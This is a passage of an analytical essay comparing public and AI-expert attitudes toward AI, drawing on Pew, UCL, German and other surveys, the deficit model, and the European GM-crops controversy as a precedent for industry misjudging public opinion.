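Some of the strongest objections to AI concern uses in which no one would be hurt. The Pew Research Center asked Americans what role AI should play in various activities, and Eileen Yam, its director of science and society research, discussed the answers with the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025. The largest shares said AI should play no role in advising people about faith in God (73%) or judging whether two people could fall in love (66%). Smaller shares said the same about governing the country (60%), selecting juries (47%) and mental health support (36%).

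By contrast, 70% accepted AI that searches for financial crimes, 70% accepted AI that looks for fraud in government benefits, and 61% accepted AI that identifies criminal suspects. Yam says people welcome AI that analyzes large amounts of data, such as for weather forecasts and new medicines, but reject it in the most personal parts of life.

Dread predicts some of these answers poorly. More people accept AI that identifies criminal suspects than AI that matches couples, although a mistake by the first could send an innocent person to prison and a mistake by the second wastes an evening. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a survey of 10,294 people in China, found a similar pattern. Respondents rated the acceptability of eleven applications from 1 to 7, and household robots scored highest (5.66) and virtual companions lowest (3.96).

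Not everyone rejects AI in human relationships, however. The Germans surveyed by Brauner and colleagues viewed AI favorably as a conversation partner in elderly care, and 45% of Americans in the Pew survey saw at least some role for AI in mental health support. People may accept AI that relieves loneliness more readily than AI that judges a relationship, but neither survey tested this.

People's concerns about children also focus more on relationships and character than on injury. When Pew asked people to describe AI's main risks in their own words, a schoolteacher worried that children would never develop curiosity, creativity and critical thinking if AI spared them the struggle of learning. Far more Americans expected AI to worsen people's creativity and ability to form relationships than expected it to improve them. Without an experiment, it is hard to know from these survey answers whether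 a homework tool would alarm parents more than the same tool sold to adults.

People may also reject a use of AI on principle. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of military AI, separately measures the belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whatever the results. Evidence that an autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians could reassure someone who worries about mistakes, but it gives someone who objects to machines deciding at all no reason to change their mind.

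### Which features the two factors cover

The table sorts the features by whether they are among the characteristics behind dread risk or unknown risk. The sorting is an interpretation, since none of these researchers measured both factors.

| Feature | Evidence that it alarms people | Fit with the factors |
|---|---|---|
| Serious consequences of mistakes | Large effect in one experiment, but the product changed too | Dread (fatal, catastrophic) |
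| Autonomy without supervision | Small effects in several experiments, larger when stakes are high | Dread (uncontrollable) |
| Use of data without consent | Clear effects in two experiments | Dread (involuntary) |
| Who receives the data | No detectable effect in one experiment | Dread (unfair) |
| AI taking over human jobs | Surveys only | Partly dread (involuntary, unfair) |
| Harm to children's development | Survey answers in people's own words | Partly dread (future generations), partly unknown (delayed) |
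| Hidden use of AI | Patients react badly when nobody tells them | Unknown (unobservable) |
| Human-like feelings | Inconsistent effects across three experiments | Neither |
| Intrusion into love, faith and companionship | Surveys only | Neither |
| Objection in principle to machines deciding | Surveys only | Neither |
| Sense of betrayal | One experiment | Neither |

None of these experiments varied newness, so it is missing from the table. History suggests that newness alone isn't enough to cause alarm. Yam recalled a Pew poll from 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, in which 62% liked having access to so much information. She thinks one difference is that people chose to go online, but often don't know when they are dealing with AI. If so, hidden and involuntary exposure matters more than newness, which would fit the weak results for newness in the psychometric studies.

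The experiments support dread more strongly than unknown risk as an explanation for alarm about AI, and the best-supported parts of dread are lack of control and lack of consent. Developers can address both without removing the capability, by adding a human check or asking people for consent.

The features that dread and unknown risk don't cover mostly involve a machine doing something that people think only humans should do. Sjöberg proposed adding a factor for how unnatural a risk seems, which might capture some of them. A developer who scored a matchmaking program only on dread and unknown risk would probably conclude that nobody could object, since customers choose to use it and it doesn't kill anyone.

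A person who wants AI to have no role in matchmaking may just find the idea silly, and Pew's question can't distinguish distaste from alarm. The third of Americans who didn't rule it out would also be a large market. The objection might matter much more if a dating service people already used switched to AI without asking them.

### What a hypothetical scenario can show

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) gives the main arguments for vignettes, which are that researchers can combine features freely and study situations that would be complicated or unethical to stage. It also shows how to save money by testing fewer combinations. Four features with two versions each make 16 combinations, but eight well-chosen ones are enough to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

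However, the smaller design mixes up some of the effects that features have in combination. For example, among British participants, independence added to the perceived risk of a car but not of a cleaning robot. A developer who suspects that two features are alarming only together should test all four combinations of them.

A vignette can also exaggerate or understate a feature's importance. Almost every sentence describing Corion differed between versions, whereas a customer might never notice how independently a real assistant works. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that asking people how afraid they are may make them more afraid. Experience changes opinions too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, reports that people who have used a car's self-driving features tend to accept such vehicles more readily.

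Most of these experiments also recruited their participants from online panels. Random assignment still makes the comparison between versions fair, but the size of the effect may differ in the general population. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* instead used a large probability sample of Germans, who judged imaginary medical systems that varied in autonomy, cost, reliability and transparency.

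Even an accurate measure of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. Tran and colleagues found that 82% of the ChatGPT users they surveyed considered chatbot conversations sensitive, and that on average the users doubted their chats would stay private. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and more than a third had discussed their finances. A developer relying on these users' stated concerns would have expected them to be more careful.

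A scenario tests reactions only to the description its author thought of. If Ring had asked people about a feature that helps neighbours find lost dogs, most would probably have liked it. After the advertisement, critics described the same feature as a surveillance network, and Ring could have tested reactions to that description only if it had thought of it beforehand.

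## Surveys of AI experts and the public side by side

The vignette experiments included only the public, so they cannot show whether the people who build AI would have answered differently. Several research teams have put the same questions to AI experts and the public, and the experts' answers are usually more positive. Experts might see less danger in AI, give the same danger less weight, or expect more good from it. The explanation matters to developers because staff who overlook danger may release something harmful, while staff who expect too much good may release something few people want.

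### The gap in the United States

The largest American comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from its probability panel in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, keeping those who lived in the US and worked on AI. They included university researchers and company staff. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers, and the results represent only the experts who replied.

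The table gives the main results in percentages. The figures for the economy, schools, medical care and personal relationships come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which reprints Pew's data.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
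| AI will benefit me personally | 76 | 24 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 69 | 21 |
| Positive effect on medical care | 84 | 44 |
| Positive effect on schools | 61 | 24 |
| Positive effect on personal relationships | 22 | 7 |
| Very concerned about job losses | 25 | 56 |
| Very concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
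| Very concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
| Very concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57 | 55 |

Experts and the public differ most on AI's benefits. Experts are as worried as the public about false information and bias. The two groups disagree more about job loss than about any other harm: 64% of the public expects AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Experts are more pessimistic about truck drivers, however: 62% expect fewer jobs for them, compared with 33% of the public.

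The truck driver example suggests one reason the experts are more optimistic, which is that they expect the technology to work. Stanford HAI also describes a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts and the public made 68 forecasts about AI. On questions about capabilities, the two groups agreed in 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts thought generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public thought 10%. People who doubt that AI will do much have little reason to expect much good from it. The experts were not always more accurate, though. The public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, and Live Science reported that OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026.

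A third of the public is unsure whether AI will help or harm them personally, but this uncertainty widens the gap between the public and experts only slightly. Among people who chose help or harm, 36% of the public and 84% of experts expect a benefit, a gap of 48 points compared with 52 among all respondents.

### The same harms, more benefits

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts are optimistic because they overlook harms. If so, they should name fewer harms than the public does, or different ones. In June and July 2024, the University College London team surveyed 4,260 researchers in 92 countries who had published AI papers. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The team compared the answers with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public.

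Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less contact between people. But fewer than 1% of the researchers said that AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

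The two groups are also close on consent for training data. Among academics, 47% said that companies should train models only on work whose creators have given explicit permission, as did 43% of researchers in industry. The figure for the British public was 37%, or 49% excluding the quarter who had no opinion. OpenAI drew complaints about consent when it launched Sora with an opt-out policy for copyright holders. If OpenAI's researchers resemble those surveyed, many of them would have understood the complaints.

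Researchers seem to differ from the public in whom they blame. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Nearly a quarter mentioned people misusing it, overusing it or trusting it blindly, while 3.2% mentioned the profit motive and 2.1% the conduct of technology companies. An engineer who blames users for harm may be slow to expect anger at the company.

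*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) compares about 2,200 American scientists who had published on AI, 16.5% of whom worked in industry, with a national sample of 2,700 adults. Both groups rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain).

| Effect of AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
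| Improve people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

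The five benefits average 4.8 among scientists and 3.9 among the public. The five risks average 4.6 in both groups.

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) used these data to sort people by how much risk and how much benefit they see. O’Donovan and colleagues report the size of each group, in percent:

| Attitude | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | High | Low | 20.6 | 4.4 |
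| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Sceptical | Low | High | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Ambiguous | Middling | Middling | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2 | 3.1 |

In total, 50% of scientists and 47% of the public see high risks (the ambivalent and sceptical groups combined). High benefits are seen by 62% of scientists and 26% of the public (the positive and ambivalent groups combined).

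The group sizes depend on the statistical method. Bao's dissertation, which classified the scientists and the public separately, put 21% of scientists in the sceptical group instead of 9.5%. But it leads to the same conclusion, since 62% of each population fell into a group that saw high risks. A bigger weakness is that the public answered in early 2020 and the scientists in spring 2022, both before ChatGPT's launch. Since Americans became much more concerned about AI in 2023, the two groups may no longer see equal risk.

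### Whether experts give risk less weight

A comparison from Germany did find a gap in perceived risk. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave the 71 scenarios from their German survey to 119 academics who work on AI, and compared the answers with those of the 1,100 members of the public. On the scale from −100 to +100, the averages were:

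| Rating | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Even the academics rated these scenarios slightly negatively overall. The scientists in Bao's survey may have matched the public on risk partly because Bao asked how likely a harm was, while Brauner and colleagues asked respondents how risky a scenario was for them personally. An academic can expect AI to displace many workers without expecting to be one of them. For the scenario in which AI threatens "my professional future", the academics rated the risk at −13.3 and the public at 15.1.

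Brauner and colleagues then examined how people combine risk and benefit into an overall judgment. They averaged each person's ratings and fitted an equation to each group:

- Academics: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Brauner and colleagues concluded that experts discount AI's risks more heavily than the public does. Among academics who see the same benefit in AI, those who rate its risk 10 points higher value AI about 2 points less on average. Among members of the public, the difference is 3.6 points. Academics give benefit 3.19 times as much weight as risk, and the public gives it 1.95 times as much.

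But the difference in weights does not explain why academics like AI more. Putting the academics' average ratings into the public's equation gives +0.2, a little higher than the academics' own −4.0. Putting the public's ratings into the academics' equation gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's own −19.7. The academics' equation also has a lower constant, which offsets the difference in weights.

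So the gap comes from the ratings, mostly those of benefit. The academics rated benefit 20.5 points higher than the public did and risk 15.4 points lower. Under the public's weights, the difference in benefit ratings accounts for 14.4 points of overall value and the difference in risk ratings for 5.6, so benefit makes up 72% of the ratings' combined effect. Under the academics' weights, it makes up 81%.

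The ratio of 3.19 is also uncertain. With only 119 academics, the margin of error on their risk weight runs from about 0.08 to 0.31, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 8. It also describes differences between people. When Brauner and colleagues instead compared scenarios, as in the equation for the German public given earlier, the academics marked down a risky scenario about as much as the public did (weights of −0.483 and −0.504) and gave benefit somewhat more weight (0.795 against 0.710).

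The academics gave a higher risk rating than the public to 17 of the 71 scenarios, some of which appear below.

| Scenario | Risk, academics | Risk, public | Benefit, academics | Benefit, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives cars | −11.1 | 36.1 | 54.6 | 22.3 |
| Decides on medical treatments | 12.8 | 45.9 | 55.1 | 5.8 |
| Administers justice | 39.5 | 64.6 | 22.2 | −26.0 |
| Destroys many jobs | 46.4 | 48.7 | 13.0 | −13.6 |
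| Determines warfare | 72.0 | 66.4 | 1.1 | −23.0 |
| Is misused by criminals | 77.8 | 68.4 | −61.9 | −27.0 |
| Favours certain groups of people | 62.3 | 38.2 | −47.8 | −21.2 |
| Supervises our behaviour in public | 61.5 | 45.8 | −1.0 | 4.1 |

Each scenario has only about 25 ratings from academics, so a gap of less than about 25 points may be due to chance. The larger gaps suggest that academics are less worried than the public about AI that does a skilled job, such as driving or treating patients, but they seem at least as worried about AI that gives some people power over others. They rated the overall value of AI that supervises public behaviour at −51.0, compared with the public's −21.9. This suggests Ring could have learned more about the likely objections to Search Party from a few AI academics than from its customers' silence.

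### Similar forecasts, different caution

A May 2024 survey fits less well with the idea that AI experts and the public differ mainly over benefits. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 825 American adults, whether AI could ever have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain.

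The two groups made similar forecasts. The typical researcher put the chance that such AI already existed at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The typical member of the public said 5%, 30% and 60%. But the groups disagreed about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, compared with 17% of researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate immediately, compared with 41% of researchers. The public was also more likely to think such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI (59%, compared with 46% of researchers).

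People can therefore expect the same future as the researchers and still want much more caution. Some of that caution may come from expecting less benefit, since people have little reason to accept even a small risk for something they don't want. Some also seems to come from greater worry about the danger itself. Dreksler and colleagues also found that a majority of the public, but not of researchers, thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. That may help explain why AI judges frightened people in so many countries. An engineer who thinks a judge only needs to reach the right verdict could easily miss this objection.

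### Sex, country and who replied

Some of these gaps could come from the experts' gender rather than their knowledge. Women are usually warier of AI, and men made up 78% of the academics in the German comparison, 79% of Bao's scientists and 81% of the researchers in the University College London survey.

Pew's figures allow a rough correction for the high share of men among its experts. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the US, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. The expert average was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the average would have been about 50%, and the gap between experts and the public would have shrunk from 39 points to 33. The imbalance between men and women among the experts therefore accounts for about a sixth of the gap. Female experts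 were also more positive than men in the general public (36% to 22%).

Among the scientists in Bao's study, men expected more benefit from AI than their colleagues did, but saw no more or less risk once other characteristics were held constant. In the University College London survey, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%). A mostly male team may therefore underestimate how many people doubt a product's usefulness, and may think less about whom it treats unfairly.

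Nationality explains little of the gap between experts and the public in these surveys. Pew's experts and public all lived in the US. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from around the world with the British public, but found no substantial differences when they checked the British researchers separately. In the German study, 77 of the 119 academics worked in Germany. Every public sample came from the US, Britain or Germany, however, which limits how far the results apply. Stanford HAI reports that people in China and much of Southeast Asia are far more enthusiastic about AI, so the gap could be much smaller there.

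Low response rates are a more serious worry. Only 5.3% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, while about 8% replied to Bao and 6.2% to Dreksler and colleagues. Enthusiasts may be more willing to answer questions about AI, but the difference in willingness would have to be large to explain gaps of this size. In the University College London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits at least matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. If researchers actually held the same views as the public, those with the favourable view would have to be five times as likely to reply as the rest to produce the 87% figure.

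Bao found that scientists who replied only after reminders were similar in age and sex to those who replied at once, which is mild evidence against nonresponse bias. Dreksler and colleagues did more to prevent this bias by paying researchers the equivalent of $50 and not revealing the exact topic in the invitation.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the experts' optimism. In the University College London survey, 71% of the researchers had a PhD. None of these studies compared AI experts with equally educated people from other fields, such as historians or chemists, so they can't show how much of the optimism comes from working on AI.

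### Academics standing in for company staff

Most of these experts do not work for the companies that release AI products, and affiliation bias may make company staff even more favourable. Pew's data support this on one question. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, close to the public's 59%, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The two groups of experts had similar confidence in the government, so the difference does not come from a general tendency to trust institutions.

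Industry researchers look less complacent about the harms themselves. In the University College London survey, they were slightly more likely than others to name job losses (9% against 7%) or hype (7% against 4%) as their main worry. Almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. These differences are small, and "industry" covers many firms that have never released a chatbot.

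Views at the few companies at the frontier of AI development may differ from those of both AI experts and the public. In July 2026, staff from rival laboratories published a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees had backed a July letter calling for such tools.

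Concern about human extinction even seems to be the reverse of what affiliation bias would predict, with some insiders more worried than many members of the public had realised. The German academics thought it very unlikely that AI would destroy humanity within ten years (−76.0, against −19.8 for the public), and only 3.4% of the researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their main worry. Yet Jacob Coxon's September 2026 post resigning from Anthropic and accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic among people who had just learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

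The letter does not show how many colleagues declined to sign, so it cannot stand in for a survey. Axios judged in early 2026 that most people at AI companies were still optimistic that the technology could be steered without great damage to society or large job losses. That is a journalist's impression, but it is compatible with the letter. Bao's largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, and someone with that view could sign a call for brakes and keep building AI.

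Dreksler and colleagues recommended surveying the developers of frontier systems directly. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, has since invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet. The questions are about whether employees can raise concerns safely, so the answers would not show how they rate the risks and benefits that the public has rated.

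## What AI developers believe about the public

Insiders can disagree with the public and still know what it thinks, so the gaps described in the last section don't show that insiders misjudge public opinion. Few researchers have asked insiders about the public, and most of those asked what insiders think of the public's judgment rather than testing whether insiders could predict it.

### Worrying too much, understanding too little

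In the University College London survey of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than researchers elsewhere to agree that the public is too worried about AI's risks. Company and university researchers agreed in similar numbers that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

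The difference between companies and universities on the first statement looks like affiliation bias again. But insiders can agree that people worry too much without misjudging public opinion. Their agreement combines an estimate of how worried people are with a view of how worried they ought to be, and the estimate could be accurate. If anything, insiders who agree have noticed the worry, which is evidence against the idea that the industry doesn't know people are unhappy.

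The researchers were asked what one thing worried them most about AI. About 200 of the 3,718 answers (5.4%) were about non-experts misunderstanding it, which made this the fifth most common worry. One researcher was troubled by people's inability to see that current AI is "not intelligent". Another wanted people to know generally how AI works, as they do with a washing machine. Only about four answers (0.1%) named the lack of public involvement in decisions about AI.

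The full report on the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), concludes that researchers tend to have a "deficit model" of the public. It also finds that they want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", or roughly, in how society uses AI and not in what gets built. Although they want AI to reflect human values, they pay little attention to social science research, which is where most measurements of public opinion are.

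People who are alarmed about AI can also think that the public misunderstands it. *Why They're Worried* (2023) is based on interviews with experts who signed the "pause letter", the March 2023 open letter that called for a halt to training the most powerful models. Most of them felt there was a significant gap between the reality of AI and the mainstream understanding of it. One complained that AI's abilities are misunderstood and that its potential harm gets too little thought.

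### The deficit model

The deficit model is the belief that people distrust a technology because they do not understand it. In Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, Roshni Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, attributes the UCL finding to AI researchers' assumption that low trust comes from low AI literacy. Politicians make the assumption too. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, on a "fearful public" that fails to grasp innovation.

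If the model were right, people who know more would be calmer, and explaining a technology would calm the rest. The first prediction has some support for science in general. *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (Nick Allum and colleagues, 2008) pooled nearly 200 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts were slightly more favourable to science. For particular technologies, the link can reverse. A British study by Geoffrey Evans and John Durant (1995) found that better-informed people were more positive about science as a whole but more opposed to morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos.

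AI seems to be one of the exceptions. The Royal Institution's *What do the UK public really think about science?* reports that people in Britain who feel informed about a technology have usually been more positive about it. Many adults now say they feel relatively informed about AI, yet 36% think its risks outweigh its benefits and 33% think the reverse. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the survey evidence, gives the deficit model slightly more support. It concludes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can also be more concerned about certain risks or uses. Similarly, in the Quinnipiac poll described earlier, Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were both the most excited and the most likely to be very concerned.

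Most of these studies rely on self-reported knowledge, a poor measure that can overstate or understate what people actually know. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites a 2020 survey of Australians in which most participants had an adequate working understanding of AI even when they said they lacked knowledge.

Modhvadia replies to the AI researchers that the public has nuanced views that "do not rely on having knowledge of the technical detail". Her own survey partly supports this. Black and Asian people in Britain were much more concerned than others about facial recognition in policing, and people can know whom the police tend to stop without knowing how a neural network matches faces. But the same survey found that while 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Telling the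 other 82% about this use seems unlikely to make them calmer.

Insiders are probably right that most people do not understand AI's risks in any technical sense. The mistake is to treat this as the reason for the opposition. Loakman and Lin's study is a curious example, because it contains a better explanation than the one its authors end with. In 2025 they surveyed 76 practitioners, mostly academics, and 212 members of the public, recruiting both through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts. Of the public, 90% opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted material without explicit consent, and 4% were in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. Loakman and Lin suggest that the two groups have different interests: practitioners find licensing slow and expensive and gain from faster progress, while many other people see companies profiting from unpaid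 work and their own jobs under threat. Nothing in that explanation involves ignorance, yet their conclusion calls for a better-informed public. (It also asks practitioners to engage more.)

A developer who believes the deficit model may know how worried people are today and still misjudge how worried they will be next year. If a poll finds that 52% of people are concerned, such a developer expects the figure to fall as people learn about the product and start using it. Pew's polls of American adults have shown no such fall since 2023.

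### The precedent of genetically modified crops

The best-documented case of an industry acting on the deficit model comes from agriculture. In the autumn of 1996, Europe received its first shipments of American soybeans that the agricultural company Monsanto had genetically modified (GM) to survive its weedkiller. The European Union had approved the beans, and American farmers were adopting them quickly. European retailers had asked for separate supplies, but exporters mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. Monsanto evidently expected regulators' approval and farmers' enthusiasm to be enough.

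Europeans accepted some GM food at first. In 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well for a couple of years.

As hostility grew, Monsanto spent about £1 million in 1998 on British newspaper advertisements explaining the benefits of food biotechnology. That autumn its pollster, Stanley Greenberg, reported in a memo that public support was collapsing. Greenpeace obtained the memo and published it. British supermarkets soon promised to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and GM tomato purée disappeared from the shelves. The EU authorised no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004.

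Monsanto's leaders then admitted that they had misjudged the public. Robert Shapiro, the chief executive, told a Greenpeace conference in October 1999 that the company had probably antagonised more people than it had persuaded. A year later his successor, Hendrik Verfaillie, said that Monsanto had failed to recognise how far the technology raised issues of ethics, choice and trust, and that its explanations of the science had struck people as arrogant.

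These statements have the same weakness as Sam Altman's remarks about GPT-4o, because executives made them after the fact and needed to repair a reputation. Still, they describe a fairly specific mistake. Monsanto had polling data. The European Commission had been polling citizens about biotechnology since 1991, and Greenberg was tracking opinion for the company. By 1998 at the latest, Monsanto knew that people were hostile, but it misunderstood why, and so it bought advertisements.

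Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues examined such mistakes in the EU-funded study *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), known as PABE. They interviewed and observed officials, company staff and others involved in the GM debate in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and recorded what these people believed about the public. They also held more than 50 focus groups with ordinary citizens in the same countries. They compared those beliefs with the focus group findings and listed ten "myths" about the public. The table paraphrases five of them.

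| What many officials and companies believed | What the focus groups were like |
|---|---|
| People object because they are ignorant of the science | Participants knew little genetics, but argued from how companies and regulators had behaved in the past |
| People are either for or against GM products | Most were ambivalent, and judged one use differently from another |
| People unreasonably demand zero risk | They took it for granted that life is risky, and distrusted officials who denied any uncertainty |
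| People lost trust in regulators because of mad cow disease | They saw the handling of mad cow disease as typical of how institutions behave |
| Sensational media coverage manipulates people | They were sceptical of the media too |

Participants kept asking who needed the products, who would profit, who had decided to introduce them, and why nobody had told the public beforehand. A lecture on genetics would not answer these questions. The same questions could also be asked about the launch of Sora or Ring's advertisement.

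PABE is limited evidence that officials misjudged the public. A few hundred people in focus groups are not a probability sample, and the researchers had to interpret long conversations, so they may have found what they expected. The officials made no numerical predictions to check. They may also have been right about averages on at least one point. PABE calls it a myth that people accept GM medicines and reject GM food, but European polls found much more support for the medical uses. Marris and colleagues object to the conclusion that people judge by category, because participants cared about whether a product was useful, well tested and freely chosen.

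Officials were also right that people knew little genetics. In the EU's 1996 poll, only 35% correctly rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Industry often cited that figure, but it doesn't explain why the same public was buying tomato purée clearly labelled as GM. No one seems to have done a comparable study inside AI companies.

### Guesses that researchers have checked

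At least one survey asked AI insiders to predict the public's answer and then scored the predictions. Dreksler and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely it was that an AI with subjective experience, such as seeing or feeling pain, would exist by 2034. They then asked the same people to predict the median answer among AI researchers and among the public. The table gives the results in percentages.

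| Who guessed | Whose answer | Median guess | Average guess | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 269 AI researchers | The public's | 50 | 52.8 | 30 |
| 269 AI researchers | Other researchers' | 50 | 43.8 | 25 |
| 385 members of the public | Researchers' | 50 | 48.2 | 25 |
| 385 members of the public | The public's | 40 | 43.9 | 30 |

The researchers thought the public considered conscious AI about 20 points more likely than it did. They overestimated their own colleagues' belief in it by nearly as much, and the public overestimated the researchers' belief by about 20 points too, so if this is a failure of insight, it is not specific to AI researchers.

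The other half of the sample instead named the year when the chance would reach 50%. The median answer was 2050 among both the researchers and the public. The median researcher guessed 2050 for other researchers, which was correct, and 2040 for the public, which was ten years too early.

It isn't clear how much the 20-point error means. Many people answer 50% when they have no idea, and three of the four median guesses in the table are exactly 50. The target itself also moves with the wording. Earlier in the same survey, people chose from a list the earliest date by which AI would be more likely than not to have subjective experience. Among the public, 18% chose 2024 and 36% chose 2034. That makes 54% who put the chance above half by 2034, so on this question the median member of the public would be at 50% or more, and the researchers' guess would have been about right. (This earlier question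 used a shorter definition of subjective experience, which may account for part of the difference.)

The survey is also limited because it sampled researchers who publish, not staff who release products. The public sample matched American adults on age, sex, ethnicity and politics but was not a probability sample, and some of the researchers lived outside the US. The guesses concerned a forecast about technology, so an insider could guess wrong and still predict accurately how many people would object to a face-recognition feature.

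Eileen Yam told Wiblin about a second, rougher check from Pew, in which nearly 80% of AI experts thought people in the US interact with AI almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they did. Wiblin, who counts himself an insider, concluded that he and almost everyone he talks to about AI are "completely out of touch" with how the public feels. But as Yam pointed out, people don't always know when they are interacting with AI. Scrolling through a social media feed or using a spam filter counts, so the experts' estimate may be more accurate. The experts might still miss that people scrolling through a feed don't think of it as using AI and never agreed to it.

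Forecasts of future public opinion are weaker evidence of what developers believe. In early 2025, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, only two of whom worked in industry, about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts predicted what share of citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one appeared, supposing that this happened by 2040. The median answer was between 55% and 66%, depending on the kind of expert. The experts also expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm, and little for giving them full civil rights.

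Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and perhaps nobody ever will, because that would require agreement that a digital mind exists. Caviola and Saad also asked the experts to guess one another's answers, which they could check. Each group expected its peers to predict a more sceptical public than those peers actually predicted, so even people who have thought hard about a subject can misread a small circle of colleagues who have done the same.

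### Two ways to misread other people

Psychologists and economists have described two habits that could lead AI developers to misjudge the public. The first is the false consensus effect, the tendency to think that one's own choices and opinions are more common than people who choose differently think they are. Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House demonstrated it in 1977. In their best-known experiment, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's", and then to estimate how many other students would agree to do so. Students who had agreed thought that 62% of others would, while those who had refused thought that only 33% would.

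Using your own choice to predict other people's can be reasonable, as Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989, because your choice is one piece of evidence about what people do. Suppose you start out thinking that every share of students willing to wear the board, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. After seeing one person agree, your best estimate is two-thirds, and after seeing one person refuse, it is one-third. The same holds if the only person you have seen is yourself, and the students' estimates were very close to these figures. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement showed in 1994 that people do make mistakes when they have more evidence. Even after being told how other people had answered, they gave their own answer more weight than a stranger's.

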